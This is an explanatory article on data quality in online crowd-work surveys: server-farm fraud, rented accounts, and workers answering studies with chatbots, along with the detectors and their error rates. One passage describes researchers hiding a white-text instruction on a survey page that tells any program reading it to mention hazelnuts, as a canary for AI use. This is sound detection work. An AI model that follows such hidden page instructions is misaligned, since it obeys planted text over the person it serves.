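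Some of the accounts were clearly connected. One respondent wrote that the candidate had resigned, which happened only in a version of the campaign video that this respondent hadn't watched. Others submitted the same description of their breakfast at the same moment. Ryan concluded that at least 9.4% of the responses were fraudulent, and that a person was producing them with the help of a program. Coordinates alone weren't enough to identify the fraud, because similar answers came from places other than Buffalo and many honest respondents shared coordinates with a stranger by chance.

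### Bots or people abroad

Three accounting researchers, Sean Dennis, Brian Goodson and Chris Pearson, had started looking into bad answers weeks before Bai's post. They looked up the internet addresses behind the answers, expecting to find home internet providers such as Verizon or AT&T. Instead they found server farms with names like "Joe's Data Center", according to the University of Kentucky's *MTurk research UK's Gatton College faculty making waves*. Server farms are buildings full of computers that people can rent and use from anywhere. A survey website records the location of the rented computer, so someone on another continent can appear to be in Buffalo.

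*Online Worker Fraud and Evolving Threats to the Integrity of MTurk Data* (2019) reported "alarming proportions" of such respondents in two studies. Dennis, Goodson and Pearson warned in the paper that blocking server farms would not solve the problem for long. Internet addresses were not designed to identify individuals, so people who wanted to hide their location would probably find other ways.

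The server farms explained the repeated coordinates, but either people or programs could have been using them. CloudResearch, a company then called TurkPrime that helps researchers run studies on Mechanical Turk, tried to find out which. In *After the Bot Scare*, Moss and Litman describe how the company invited 560 workers who had submitted more than 80% of their tasks from server farms to take a survey. More than 140 took it, and CloudResearch compared them with 100 other workers.

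| Test | Server-farm users | Other workers |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a CAPTCHA | 100% | 100% |
| Leave blank a hidden form that only a program would fill in | 100% | 100% |
| Pass a four-question test of basic English | Fewer than half | 96% |
| Name a pictured eggplant | 89% wrote "brinjal" | 95% wrote "eggplant" |

"Brinjal" is the usual word for eggplant in Indian English. The server-farm users also took nearly twice as long as the others, which would be strange for a program built to earn money quickly. More than half of them answered a personality questionnaire so inconsistently that they could have been choosing at random.

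This is good evidence that the survey respondents were human. It is weaker evidence that the platform had no bots, because a program might never have responded to an emailed invitation. It also doesn't rule out Ryan's suspicion that people were using software to fill in several surveys at once. CloudResearch also had an interest in the result, since it offered researchers tools for blocking server farms.

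Litman's team later invited respondents who looked like bots to video interviews and found people abroad who spoke little English and wanted to earn money, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. In 2022, however, Webb and Tangney reported that only 14 of their 529 Mechanical Turk respondents were human. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers*, called this "radically misleading" and blamed the way the pair had collected their data. Webb and Tangney had treated failed attention checks as a sign of a bot, although people often fail them.

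### How much false locations changed results

Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020), in *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, checked the internet addresses of 24,930 respondents to 38 surveys that had asked for Americans. In the summer and autumn of 2018, about 20% of respondents had connected from abroad or through a server that hid their location. The figure was already above 15% in April 2015, but nobody had raised an alarm then.

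Among people abroad who had not hidden their location, perhaps because they forgot, about 18% were in Venezuela and 12% in India. Venezuela's inflation was heading towards one million percent at the time, and The Monkey Cage suggested that the economic crisis had pushed people into survey work. CloudResearch's eggplant test points much more strongly to India. The findings don't conflict, because people who hide their location may come from different countries than people who don't.

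In August 2018, Kennedy and colleagues ran a survey with 576 respondents and five new quality checks, such as asking for a birth year at the start and an age at the end.

| How the respondent connected | Share of respondents | Failed at least one check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary American address | 82% | 2.8% |
| Server that hides the location | 12% | 23.9% |
| Foreign address, not hidden | 4% | 32.0% |

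The two suspicious groups made up a sixth of the sample but nearly two-thirds of the people who failed at least one of the five checks. Even so, about three-quarters of the people in those groups passed all five.

Although they passed, their answers were worse than everyone else's. Party and ideology are closely related among Americans, and the correlation between them was 0.86 for respondents with ordinary American addresses but about 0.45 for the two suspicious groups. Scores on questions about American politics didn't expose them. Respondents who hid their location answered an average of 2.3 of four questions correctly, compared with 2.7 for the ordinary group. They were probably looking up the answers, since they spent 135 seconds on the questions and the ordinary group spent 30.

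The survey also contained an experiment, in which the differences between conditions were only about 28% as large among the suspicious respondents as among the others. If 83% of a sample shows the full effect and 17% shows 28% of it, the average should be 0.83 + 0.17 × 0.28, or 88% of the true effect. The actual figure was 87%. Kennedy and colleagues would have drawn the same conclusions with or without the suspicious respondents, but including such respondents could make a small effect disappear.

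Careless answers do more damage when a survey asks about rare behaviour. Suppose a survey has 900 honest respondents, of whom 1% have done something unusual, and 100 careless ones, half of whom tick "yes". Then 59 people will say they did it, and 50 of those answers will be false. In 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that some Americans were drinking bleach to prevent COVID-19. Attempts to repeat the study found serious problems with the quality of the data, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

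Kennedy and colleagues also built a filter that checked IP addresses at the start of a survey and asked people to turn off any service that hid their location. In a trial, it turned away 85 of roughly 400 people. Only one of them complained, claiming to be an American travelling abroad. The researchers took this as a sign that the filter made few mistakes, but workers turned away from a short task have little reason to complain when they can easily find another.

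When Ryan and a colleague returned to their project in December 2020, they blocked suspicious locations and duplicate addresses, verified each worker's country and excluded workers CloudResearch had flagged. These filters didn't end the problem, as Ryan reported in a post titled *Fraudulent responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk: A Fresh Cautionary Tale* (Ryan, 2020).

### Vetting workers across studies

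Address checks don't screen out careless workers who really are in the United States, and approval ratings had stopped helping. Hauser, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*, report that 49% of the researchers using CloudResearch had never rejected a submission. Researchers rejected 0.5% of 40 million submissions, while studies of data quality typically find that 8–12% of responses are poor. Many university ethics boards forbid researchers to withhold pay, so researchers may have to approve work they know is bad. Kay (2025) found that neither attention checks nor recruiting only productive, highly rated workers could fix the poor quality of data from Mechanical Turk.

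CloudResearch therefore built its own record of workers. It let researchers exclude someone from their future studies without rejecting the person's work, and it looked for workers whom several researchers had excluded. It also sent out test surveys, varying the questions so that workers couldn't learn the answers, and checked for technical signs such as a disguised location. By 2022 it had assessed about 165,000 workers, approving roughly 100,000 and blocking 65,000.

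Hauser and colleagues then gave the same survey to 300 approved workers, 300 blocked workers and 300 who met the usual standard of a 95% approval rating and 100 completed tasks.

| Measure | Approved | Usual standard | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions answered correctly, out of 6 | 5.25 | 4.61 | 3.57 |
| Attention checks passed, out of 4 | 3.87 | 3.42 | 3.02 |
| Offered more than $20 for a soft drink | 3.0% | 18.8% | 35.8% |

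The last row comes from a version of Oppenheimer and colleagues' question about how much people would pay for a drink from a fancy resort or a run-down grocery store. One person offered $780,000. The type of seller had no detectable effect on blocked workers' offers, some effect on the standard group's and a larger effect on approved workers'.

Most of the researchers worked for CloudResearch, although they had registered their plan in advance. The attention-check scores also overstate how well the vetting worked, because CloudResearch had used similar tests to choose the workers. The drink question is stronger evidence, because a researcher running a real experiment would have found the effect with one group and missed it with another.

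Vetting makes a sample less representative when it selects for a trait related to what a researcher wants to measure. If 30% of honest adults skim instructions, and vetting removes half of the skimmers and nobody else, skimmers will make up 18% of the remaining sample. A study of how many people misread medicine labels would then make the public look more careful than it is. Strict filters can also leave very few people. Hauser and colleagues found fewer than 3,500 workers with a 99% approval rating and 1,000 completed tasks. A single study of 300 people would use more than 8% of them, and the same workers would appear in study after study.

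### Renting out a verified account

Vetted lists keep a record for each account, and that record is useful only while the same person uses the account. Mechanical Turk asked Americans for bank and tax details, but Kennedy and colleagues noted that someone abroad could still work through an account that a relative had opened or an American had sold.

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a similar trade on platforms that pay people to help train AI models. Reporters found people buying, selling and renting accounts in Facebook and WhatsApp groups. Outlier, part of the data company Scale AI, came up most often. It hires around the world and pays according to what is customary in each country.

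The pay gap between countries gives account owners and hidden workers a reason to deal. One seller offered the reporters an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. The reporters, posing as an account owner in Romania, advertised for someone to do the work for 40% of the earnings. At $35 an hour, the hidden worker would get $14 and the owner would get $21 without doing any of the work. If the same worker could earn $8 an hour through an account in their own country, any share above 23% would leave them better off. A man in Kenya told the reporters that the owner of a Canadian account gave him 50%.

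Equal pay would remove that incentive, but it would not end the trade in accounts entirely. All six people who discussed doing the work were in Kenya, where Outlier's sister company, Remotasks, had operated on a large scale until it shut down there in March 2024. Some of them may have had no way to work for the company except through a rented account.

Outlier said that every contributor had to pass an identity check before working. In one test, a reporter posing as a Spanish resident let a stranger begin opening an account in the reporter's assumed name, and stopped when Outlier asked for a photo ID. A real Spanish resident willing to rent out an account could have supplied a genuine ID, with a matching name and tax details. The check can't show who uses the account after it is opened, and newer identity credentials leave the same gap if a platform asks for them only at sign-up. Repeating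 the check would make renting less convenient, but an owner who remained available could pass it again.

Outlier also said it monitored behaviour for signs of fraud, and the monitoring seems to have had some effect. A man who managed a team of hidden workers complained that the company had blocked 40 of his accounts.

Checking the quality of the work wouldn't necessarily expose these workers. One told the reporters that accounts got suspended because people submitted poor work. A skilled mathematician in Nairobi can solve problems correctly through an Italian account, and the quality is no worse for a customer who needs only correct solutions. But someone who pays for an Italian's opinion on whether a sentence sounds natural may not get one.

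The investigation shows that the trade exists but gives little idea of its size. Much of the evidence came from people advertising their services, who had reason to exaggerate. The man selling the $35 account took $100 from the reporters, demanded another $50 and never handed over the account.

### Competent workers whom location rules exclude

A worker's location matters for a survey of American voters, but usually not for labeling photos. Requesters often use location anyway, as a rough proxy for language skills, cultural knowledge or honesty.

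The server-farm users in CloudResearch's study did badly on long questions in English but well on short, simply worded ones. Their guesses at the height of Mount Everest were much more accurate than the other workers'. A requester who needs good English could accept anyone who passes the four-question test, wherever they live. Nearly all of the other workers passed it, and it would also exclude Americans who can't read the task.

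*Changes in substance use, recovery, and quality of life*, a study of Americans early in the COVID-19 pandemic, found that some people who had lied about their location were still attentive and understood the questions. Only 5% of the responses passed all its checks. Of the people who passed the strict attention and comprehension tests, 19% were probably outside the United States. The researchers had to leave them out of the main sample, but thought their answers still provided a useful comparison with other countries.

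A location rule also puts honest workers at a disadvantage. A skilled worker in Kenya who obeys the rule earns nothing from the job, while one who rents an account earns 40% or 50% of the pay. The workers from excluded countries who stay in the market are therefore those willing to deceive the requester. They can't easily complain if the account's owner keeps the money, because officially they never did the work.

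Suspicion can also fall on innocent people, because some Americans hide their internet address for privacy and others travel. The blog The Monkey Cage accused a worker of bragging online about using a Miami address to get around Amazon's rules. The worker denied doing anything wrong, and the blog withdrew the accusation and apologised.

### Three ways to screen a survey

Mechanical Turk was not the only place with this problem. Many opinion polls use opt-in samples, made up of people who sign up to take surveys for small rewards. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reports a large test by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew surveyed 11,114 people in November 2024, just after the presidential election, and compared three ways of removing bogus respondents, meaning people who make no effort to answer truthfully:

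- **Trap questions.** Pew asked whether people used Fizzypress, a social network that doesn't exist, received payments from an agency that closed in 1920, had visited the International Space Station or had served on a rare type of icebreaker. One "yes" was enough to flag someone. A tenth of respondents said they had been to the space station.
- **Automated prescreening.** CloudResearch's Sentry system asked a few questions before the survey and examined each respondent's device, browser and location. Pew let everyone continue, so that it could see what removing the failures would have done.
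- **Voter-file matching.** Pew asked for a name and address and looked for the person in a commercial database of American voters.

| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a problematic written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | About 12% |
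| Average effect of answer order, in percentage points | 7 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Harris's lead over Trump, in percentage points | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

The fourth row measures how much more often people chose an answer when it was listed first, which should rarely affect careful readers' choices. It is a fairer test of the trap questions than the second row. The traps catch people who say "yes" to everything but miss anyone who always answers "no", so removing the people they caught was bound to reduce the number of yeses.

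Matching people to real voters was the closest of the three methods to an identity check, but it made the data worse. About four-fifths of the people it removed had declined to give their name and address. These were mostly good respondents. Only 3% said "yes" to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed to share their details. Some bogus respondents also gave details, possibly someone else's, that matched a real voter. The method also removes honest people who aren't registered to vote, which matters in a survey of all adults.

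The other two methods helped, but both left noticeable order effects and some nonsense in the written answers. Prescreening also removed nearly half of the sample. Most of the people it flagged had given a poor written answer, and only 7% had failed a check for fraudulent behaviour. Pew had no independent record of which respondents were bogus, so it couldn't tell how many of the others were honest people who had answered badly that day.

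Screening out bogus respondents didn't improve the estimate of the vote, either. Trump beat Harris by about two points, while the unscreened survey showed a tie. Honest respondents leaned too far towards Harris and bogus ones tended to say they had voted for Trump, so the errors nearly cancelled out. In an earlier Pew study, people who said "yes" to almost everything claimed by large margins to have voted for Joe Biden in 2020. Mercer suggests that many bogus respondents name whoever won.

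Bogus respondents also distort survey results for particular groups, because they often claim to be young or Hispanic. Trap questions flagged people who said they were Hispanic 22 percentage points more often than white respondents. Some bogus respondents may claim to be Hispanic to qualify for more surveys, and others may just answer "yes" when asked. A filter that treated a Hispanic identity as evidence of a bogus response would penalise real Hispanic respondents.

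Pew identified about 1% of the written answers as probably AI-generated but warned that it might have missed subtler ones. The survey also took place before researchers had shown that AI agents could complete whole surveys convincingly.

Pew avoids bogus respondents in its main panel by recruiting people offline through random sampling, so nobody can sign up to join. In the earlier study, 8% of opt-in respondents said "yes" to at least 10 of 16 questions, compared with 1–2% of those in randomly sampled panels.

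## 2023–2026: People who answer with a chatbot

Checks on identity and location can show, at best, that the right person is using the account. That person can still paste the questions into a chatbot and submit its answers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by June 2023 there was evidence that workers on Mechanical Turk were using it heavily.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. Earlier researchers had used the task to study how information gets lost when people summarise, so even a good summary was useless for that purpose if a chatbot wrote it. Workers also had an unusually strong temptation to use a chatbot, because the task is laborious for a person and easy for a chatbot. Forty-four workers produced 46 different summaries.

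GPTZero, a ready-made detector, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT, so they trained their own classifier on human text from before ChatGPT and 320 ChatGPT summaries of the same abstracts. It correctly classified 99% of the examples they had kept out of the training. It rated 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be synthetic, and 15 (33%) as synthetic with at least 98% confidence. With so few summaries, the margins of error on the two estimates together ran from 20% to 61%.

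The researchers also recorded keystrokes. Workers typed only five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. This is weak evidence that the classifier is accurate, because one that wrongly flagged a fifth of human summaries would still label all five as human about a third of the time. The pasted summaries are stronger evidence. Some workers had pasted phrases from the abstract, but 13 of the pasted summaries shared little wording with it. The classifier labelled 10 of those 13 as synthetic, which suggests that the text came from a chatbot.

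### Requests and obstacles

The same group repeated the task on Prolific in July 2023, with 161 workers and no instructions about AI. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), the journal version of the study, estimates that 33–35% of the summaries were synthetic.

In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) then tried to reduce workers' use of language models. They randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task. Some workers were told not to use ChatGPT, some were told only to use their own words, and the rest got no request. Within each group, some saw the abstract as an image, some couldn't copy or paste, and some faced no obstacle.

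The researchers measured AI use by running the classifier, asking workers afterwards, and looking for strong signs such as impossibly fast work or stray text from ChatGPT's web page.

| Version of the task | Classifier | Workers' own reports | Strong signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request, no obstacle | 27.6% | 15.8% | 10.9% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| Abstract shown as an image | 21.5% | 10.4% | 2.6% |
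| Copying and pasting disabled | 24.1% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Direct request and image | 15.9% | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| Direct request, copying and pasting disabled | 15.8% | 9.1% | 0.0% |

Self-reported AI use fell by four-fifths with the direct request alone, but the classifier's estimate fell by only about an eighth, so some workers probably kept using ChatGPT and stopped admitting it. The 0.0% in the last row is also misleading because disabling paste removes one of the signs the researchers were looking for.

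Each version had only about 80 workers, so many of the differences between rows could be due to chance. Across all nine versions, the direct request and both obstacles reduced the classifier's estimate, but the request that workers use their own words made no clear difference. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study* cites the fall from 10.9% to 7.1% as evidence that explicit instructions work, but these figures are a poor choice because each represents roughly ten people or fewer.

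Only 11 of the 31 workers who left strong signs of using a chatbot admitted it. Averaged over the nine versions, 8% of workers admitted using one. If all chatbot users admitted it at the same rate as those 31, about 23% of workers would have used one, close to the classifier's average of 22%. The match may be partly luck, because the admission rate comes from just 31 people.

However, workers who received the direct request kept 5.8% fewer of the abstract's important terms, perhaps because they feared that reusing its phrases would look like cheating.

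### Asking workers whether they use a chatbot

Asking people about their AI use takes little effort and can cover far more than one task. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero surveyed about 800 people on Prolific and promised that admitting AI use wouldn't affect their eligibility for future studies. About two-thirds said they had never used a chatbot to help with open-ended survey questions, about a quarter said they sometimes did, and fewer than 10% said they did so very frequently (Zulkey, 2024, *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*). The most common reason for using AI was needing help to express their thoughts. Many also said they used it when the instructions weren't clear, which researchers can fix.

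In July 2026, Guntuku and colleagues asked 504 Prolific workers whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11.3% said yes. They gave another 1,996 workers a list experiment, which hides individual answers. These workers saw three statements, such as one about having recently abandoned a study, and reported only how many were true. For half of them, the list included a fourth statement, about using AI. If the average count is 1.50 without the fourth statement and 1.64 with it, about 14% of workers must have counted it as true.

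The estimate was 14.2%, with a margin of error from 9.7% to 18.7%. This is slightly higher than the 11.3% from direct questions, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Recording pastes and keystrokes

A survey page can also record key presses and pastes in the answer box. If a 300-character answer appears after 12 key presses, the respondent didn't type it there. Asher, Gold, Chen and Carvalho used this idea in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026). They flagged people who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer, then compared each flagged answer with the keystrokes by hand. Of 928 Prolific participants in three studies from May to July 2025, about 9% had submitted answers they couldn't have typed, although the researchers had taken steps to deter this. These participants may have used AI or got the text elsewhere.

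Estimates of chatbot use depend heavily on what counts as evidence of it. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Some of the answers obviously came from a chatbot, but people also copy text to look up a word or check their spelling. In the main study, the researchers blocked copying and pasting, and only 4.7% of participants tried it. They also added an instruction in hidden white text for any program reading the page to mention hazelnuts, and 1.6% of participants mentioned them. A few people passed every check but still submitted identical nonsense.

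Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, used a stricter rule in a survey about drones and privacy. They flagged anyone who copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, anyone who pasted text for every open-ended question, and anyone who admitted using AI. One participant had pasted "Ask ChatGPT", a button label from the chatbot's website, and deleted it before submitting.

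| Survey | Participants | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, 10 minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, 5 minutes, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk, 5 minutes | 49 | 83.7% |

The Prolific groups are too small to compare with each other. The 8% figure represents four people, and a group of 50 could by chance contain no AI users even if the true rate were 5%. The gap between Prolific and Mechanical Turk is far too large to be due to chance, but it may reflect more than chatbot use. Careless workers could have ticked "yes" to the question about AI without reading it. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

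Xu and Malkin also disabled copying and pasting for 51 other workers on Mechanical Turk. At least 27.5% still seemed to use a chatbot, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. In addition, 13.7% of the responses had no keystroke data, perhaps because those workers had switched off the code that recorded it. Xu and Malkin advised researchers to leave pasting enabled and watch for it.

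Keystroke records miss anyone who retypes a chatbot's answer, though retyping saves little time. They are also of little use for multiple-choice questions, where a worker can read the chatbot's answer in another window and click the matching option.

### Matching chat histories to submissions

Guntuku and colleagues avoided this blind spot by examining what workers had typed into ChatGPT. They asked people who had donated their ChatGPT histories to an earlier study to share their Prolific records too. The resulting sample was 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and together made 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026.

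They identified assisted submissions in three steps:

1. Find every submission during which the worker sent ChatGPT a message. There were 12,564, or 1.76% of the total.
2. Have a language model read the conversations and decide whether they concerned the study. Someone might just have been asking for a recipe while a survey was open.
3. Count the submission as assisted if ChatGPT supplied any of the content that the study wanted from the participant. Help with understanding the instructions didn't count, and neither did polishing an answer the worker had already written.

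This left 7,100 assisted submissions, or 1.00% of the total, with a margin of error from 0.72% to 1.32%. The rate didn't detectably rise over more than three years. Assistance was usually brief, and 40% of the assisted submissions involved a single question to ChatGPT.

Although assistance was rare, 68.4% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. The 5% who used it most, 21 people, accounted for 64.1% of the assisted submissions. They averaged about 217 each, compared with fewer than seven for everyone else. Even these 21 people used ChatGPT on only about one in 18 of their submissions.

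Workers used ChatGPT for much more than writing. Of the assisted submissions, 52.6% included help with a closed format, such as a rating, a multiple-choice question or a calculation with an exact answer, and 55.1% included help with something personal or subjective, such as an attitude or preference. Prolific's check for chatbot use relies on behaviour such as pasting and switching tabs, so it covers only free-text questions and would miss much of this use.

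Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions they decided on, almost the same as for unassisted ones (99.7%). In 60 of the assisted cases, the chats showed that the study had banned AI, and researchers approved all 60. They may not have noticed the AI use, but Prolific also discourages them from acting on a suspicion. Under its guidance, the techniques it recommends for reducing AI use are not in themselves grounds for rejecting someone's work.

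The study's limits could make its 1% figure too high or too low. The study covered only people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. About 63% of workers did so in a follow-up to the 2026 survey, so the rate among all workers may be lower. But 76.5% of the 408 participants also used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers couldn't see those conversations. If workers got twice as much help from other services as from ChatGPT, the total would still be about 3%. The 1% figure may also be too low because the records include studies that workers abandoned or didn't qualify for, where there was often little to get help with.

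It is harder to tell whether the donors were unusually honest. People who shared their Prolific records had used ChatGPT about as much as those who declined, but both groups had already donated a chat history. Of the 2,884 eligible people in the earlier study, only 767 completed it and donated. People who regularly used ChatGPT to answer paid studies had a good reason not to donate.

The language model's labels are a smaller concern for the 1% figure. One of the researchers labelled 100 of the overlapping submissions by hand and agreed with the model on 88. The 68.4% figure is less reliable, because one wrong label is enough to misclassify someone who never used ChatGPT on a study as someone who did.

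The result also suggests that workers under-report their AI use, even when a list experiment hides their answers. If 63% of workers use ChatGPT weekly and 68% of those have used it on a study, then at least 43% of all workers have done so, three times the list experiment's estimate. Some may have forgotten, since the 408 workers had made an average of about 1,750 submissions each and many had used ChatGPT on only a few.

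### Why the estimates differ so much

| Study | What the figure counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, Mechanical Turk | Summaries of medical abstracts | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, Prolific | Summaries of medical abstracts | 33–35% |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | Workers who say they have used AI on open-ended questions | About a third |
| Asher and colleagues, Prolific | Participants in three studies | About 9% |
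| Xu and Malkin, Prolific | Participants in a five-minute survey | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin, Mechanical Turk | Participants in a five-minute survey | 83.7% |
| Guntuku and colleagues, Prolific | Weekly ChatGPT users who have ever used it on a study | 68.4% |
| Guntuku and colleagues, Prolific | All submissions by those users | 1.00% |

Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from counting different things. Suppose a worker has a 1% chance of using a chatbot on each study. After 100 studies, there is a 63% chance that the worker has used one at least once. The share of workers who say they have ever used a chatbot will therefore be much higher than the share of answers produced with one, even if everyone tells the truth.

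The rate of AI use also depends on the task. Summarising a medical abstract is tedious work that a chatbot does well, while many Prolific studies take only a few minutes of clicking. If studies with a lot of writing make up a tenth of all submissions, and 10% of participants use AI in those studies but nobody does in the rest, the overall rate is 1%. For a study with long written answers, the 8–9% from the keystroke studies is therefore a better guide than the 1%.

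The figures also depend on which chatbots a method can detect and when researchers measure AI use. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that measuring it before the usual quality controls exaggerates the problem a typical researcher would face. They were criticizing another study, by Sean Westwood and Samuel Frederick, but their point applies to any rate measured before those controls. Of the five writers, one works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the answer, but the point is reasonable.

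### When most flags are wrong

These rates determine how far a researcher can trust a detector. Suppose a detector catches 95% of assisted answers and wrongly flags 2% of unassisted ones. Here is what it would do with 10,000 answers:

| Share of answers that are assisted | Assisted answers flagged | Unassisted answers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 9% | 855 | 182 | 82% |
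| 33% | 3,135 | 134 | 96% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row. But when only 1% of answers are assisted, there are 99 unassisted answers for every assisted one, so even a 2% error rate produces about twice as many false flags as true ones.

Whether these false positives matter depends on what the researcher does with the 293 flagged answers. Excluding them from the analysis removes nearly all of the assisted answers and about 2% of the honest ones, which may be a good trade. Refusing to pay for them would punish 198 honest people along with the 95 who used a chatbot.

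The same arithmetic applies to accuracy figures that platforms publish. Prolific reports that 98.7% of its chatbot check's flags were right in testing, a measure called precision. If half of the test answers came from a chatbot and the check caught 95% of them, it must have wrongly flagged about 1.25% of the human answers. With the same error rates, only about 43% of its flags would be right in a study where 1% of answers came from a chatbot.

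Detectors that judge the text alone can be much worse. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, asked several of OpenAI's models whether survey answers were AI-generated. Four of their seven surveys dated from 2021, before ChatGPT, so they treated every flag in those surveys as a mistake. On average, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrongly flagged 6.2% of those answers and GPT-4 wrongly flagged 42.3%. At that rate, if 1% of a study's answers were AI-assisted, only about 2% of GPT-4's flags would be right, even if it caught every assisted answer.

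A researcher who knows a detector's error rates can still use it to estimate how common assistance is:

share assisted = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In the three surveys from after ChatGPT's release, GPT-3.5-Turbo flagged an average of 30.6% of answers. The formula gives an assisted share of 26% if the model catches every assisted answer, and 45% if it catches only 60% of them. Zhang, Katoh and Pei couldn't measure the catch rate, because nobody knows which of the newer answers were assisted. The false-flag rate also varied, from 1.2% to 13.9% across the older surveys.

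Detectors do especially badly when a person writes an answer and a chatbot only polishes it. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) tested this with real answers from three surveys that predated chatbots. A detector's score was, in effect, how often it rated an AI answer as more suspicious than a human one, so guessing would score 50%. The best detector for each survey scored 81–93% on answers that a model had written from scratch, but only 64–74% on human answers that a model had reworded. Reworded answers are less of a problem for many studies, though, because they keep the person's opinion.

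Because AI use is concentrated among a few workers, checking many answers from each worker can distinguish chatbot users from honest workers who are falsely flagged. Suppose the detector in the table checks 100 answers from each worker. An honest worker will get about two flags, and fewer than one in 20,000 honest workers will get ten or more. A worker who uses a chatbot for a fifth of their answers will get about 21. Guntuku and colleagues recommend combining evidence across studies in this way, as CloudResearch did when it built its approved list.

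But this calculation assumes that false flags fall on honest workers at random. Prolific warns that simple checks on typing speed and window switching wrongly flag fast typists and people who work from notes. These workers would be flagged in study after study, so a longer record would make them look guiltier.

### What assistance does to the data

A chatbot can improve individual answers while making a set of answers less useful. In the Prolific experiment, summaries that the classifier labelled synthetic kept 40.1% of the abstract's important terms, while those it labelled human kept 31.2%. The synthetic summaries were also much more alike, with a similarity score of 45.6% compared with 27.1%. Someone who needs one good summary would prefer the synthetic ones, but someone studying how people summarise would learn almost nothing from them.

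An opinion written with a chatbot tells the researcher something new only if it is the person's own. Xu told Zulkey that she worried less about people who use AI to express a view they already hold than about people who borrow its description of what others think.

When people answer with a chatbot, their answers can also hide hostility. Zhang, Xu and Alvero compared chatbot answers with human answers from three studies done before ChatGPT's release. The human answers were more concrete and emotional, and contained more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. A workplace survey full of chatbot answers could make discrimination seem less common than it is.

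Xu and Malkin found similar differences in answers from real participants. When they asked how drone operators should handle people's data, flagged answers had a median of 31 words and four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for the rest. Only 11.1% of flagged answers asked for the data to be deleted, compared with 29.6% of the others. However, 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the other 153 came from Prolific, so some of the difference may be due to the platform rather than to chatbot use.

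In an experiment, pasted answers can dilute the measured effect, as answers from suspicious locations did in 2018. If 10% of participants paste in answers that don't depend on the experimental condition, a true effect of 0.40 standard deviations shrinks to 0.36. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is proportional to the inverse square of its size, so an effect 10% smaller needs 1 / 0.9², or about 1.23 times as many people. Asher and colleagues simulated the AI use they had found and estimated that researchers might need up to 30% more participants. If only 1% of participants used AI, the effect would fall to 0.396, which hardly any study could distinguish from 0.40.

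Chatbot assistance can also exaggerate an effect. Guntuku and colleagues cite a simulation in which assistance to 4.4% of participants inflated an estimate by 2.3 percentage points. For so few people to shift the result that far, the effect on their answers would have to be about 52 points larger than the effect on everyone else's. That could happen if a chatbot infers the purpose of the experiment and gives answers that support the hypothesis.

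Tests of knowledge or ability are more vulnerable, because assisted participants can score much higher than others, by up to 1.5 standard deviations in Asher and colleagues' studies. If 9% of a sample gains that much, the average rises by about 0.14 standard deviations. Comparisons between groups can also be biased, because some groups use AI more than others. If young and old participants are equally able, but 15% of the young and 5% of the old use a chatbot that raises their scores by 1.5 standard deviations, the young group will average 0.15 standard deviations higher.

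Removing people with poor written answers won't solve this and may keep the wrong people. Participants flagged by Asher and colleagues answered questionnaires less consistently, which suggests some of them wrote with a chatbot and clicked carelessly through everything else. Xu and Malkin found that only 67.4% of flagged participants passed a simple multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 90.9% of the others, though the difference between platforms may explain part of the gap. Before chatbots, careless respondents often gave themselves away by writing "good" or "none" in a comment box, but now the comment may be the most polished part of their response.

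AI can affect a study even if no participant uses it. Rilla and colleagues point out that people who expect to meet chatbots online may behave differently, for example by trusting a partner less in an economic game because they suspect the partner is a program. Keystroke records would show nothing unusual, since every participant would be a person typing their own answers.

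## 2025–2026: Survey answers produced with no person involved

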